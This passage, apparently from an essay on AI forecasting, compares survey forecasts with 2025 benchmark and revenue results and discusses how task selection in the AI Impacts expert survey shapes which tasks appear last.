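Forecasters have done much better when they predicted benchmark scores a year ahead. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Most of them had heard of the survey through the site's own newsletter and social media posts. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than ESPAI's respondents. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results:

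| Benchmark | Score at the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

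Two benchmark forecasts were almost exact, and only the one for Cybench missed by as much as 20 percentage points. The forecasters did less well outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion. But many of them assumed that revenue would at most triple, which would have given only $19.2 billion even from the correct figure of about $6.4 billion.

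These results provide little evidence about whose distant dates are right. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, good benchmark forecasts by people who expect HLMI in 2030 would "naively indicate" that the world is roughly on track for it. But the post adds that forecasters with later dates did about equally well. People who agree about next year's scores can still disagree by decades about HLMI because they disagree about how much the scores matter.

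LEAP's experts probably underestimated progress even on a benchmark. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the length of software task that AI can complete with an 80% success rate to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours. Most of the rise the experts expected by December had already happened. The forecast could still be right if progress stopped for the rest of the year, but hardly anyone expected that.

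A forecaster predicting a benchmark starts from a known score and a recent trend, and has to extend the trend by only a year. Brundage found that his own forecasts were best where he could extrapolate from numbers, and worse where he relied on a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was "hot". The tasks expected to be mastered last usually have no score to extrapolate from. Nobody in 2023 could say how far AI was from wiring a house, or what result on any existing test would mean it was close.

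Misjudging the speed of progress also causes larger errors in more distant dates. If progress is a third slower than expected, everything takes one and a half times as long, so a milestone expected in one year arrives six months late, and one expected in 24 years arrives 12 years late.

New methods make distant dates even harder to predict. Researchers published the transformer in 2017, a year after the first survey, so respondents could allow for unknown inventions in general but not for that one. Even without a new type of network, a particular skill can appear abruptly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of adding large numbers, which models suddenly got much better at once people prompted them to work step by step. Many such jumps are smoothed out in a benchmark of hundreds of questions, because they happen at different times, but not in a single task with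 one success condition.

Benchmarks are also built to be easy to score, so they over-represent the kind of work AI has mastered fastest. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench has clean problems and quick feedback, unlike most real AI research. A forecaster could therefore correctly predict that agents would pass the human score on RE-Bench and still give a very late date for AI writing a good machine-learning paper.

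### How the choice of tasks shapes the end of the list

Respondents can only put last the tasks that the organisers include. Without the seven tasks that AI Impacts added in 2023, the last tasks on that year's list would have been publishable theorems and the virtual world, and readers would have concluded that researchers expected machines to master abstract reasoning last. Adding one building trade was enough to put physical work among the last tasks.

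If AI Impacts had included fixing a leaking roof, cooking in a stranger's kitchen and looking after a toddler for a day on its list, physical work might well have filled most of the last places. Nothing on the list requires a machine to run a company or win back an angry customer's trust over several months, so the dates can't show whether researchers would have put such work later than mathematics.

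The ban on further human input can't be the whole reason four of the seven added tasks have such late dates. It also applies to the other three, which are software jobs, and their dates are earlier.

The tasks also overlap in subject. Three of the nine in the status table are mathematical and two are about machine-learning research, so they aren't nine separate tests of the researchers' judgement. One advance in automated proof could affect the verdicts on all three mathematical tasks, while a comparable advance in robotic hands would affect only one row. If AI Impacts had listed three building trades and one mathematical task, the same progress in AI would have made the researchers' late dates look considerably better.
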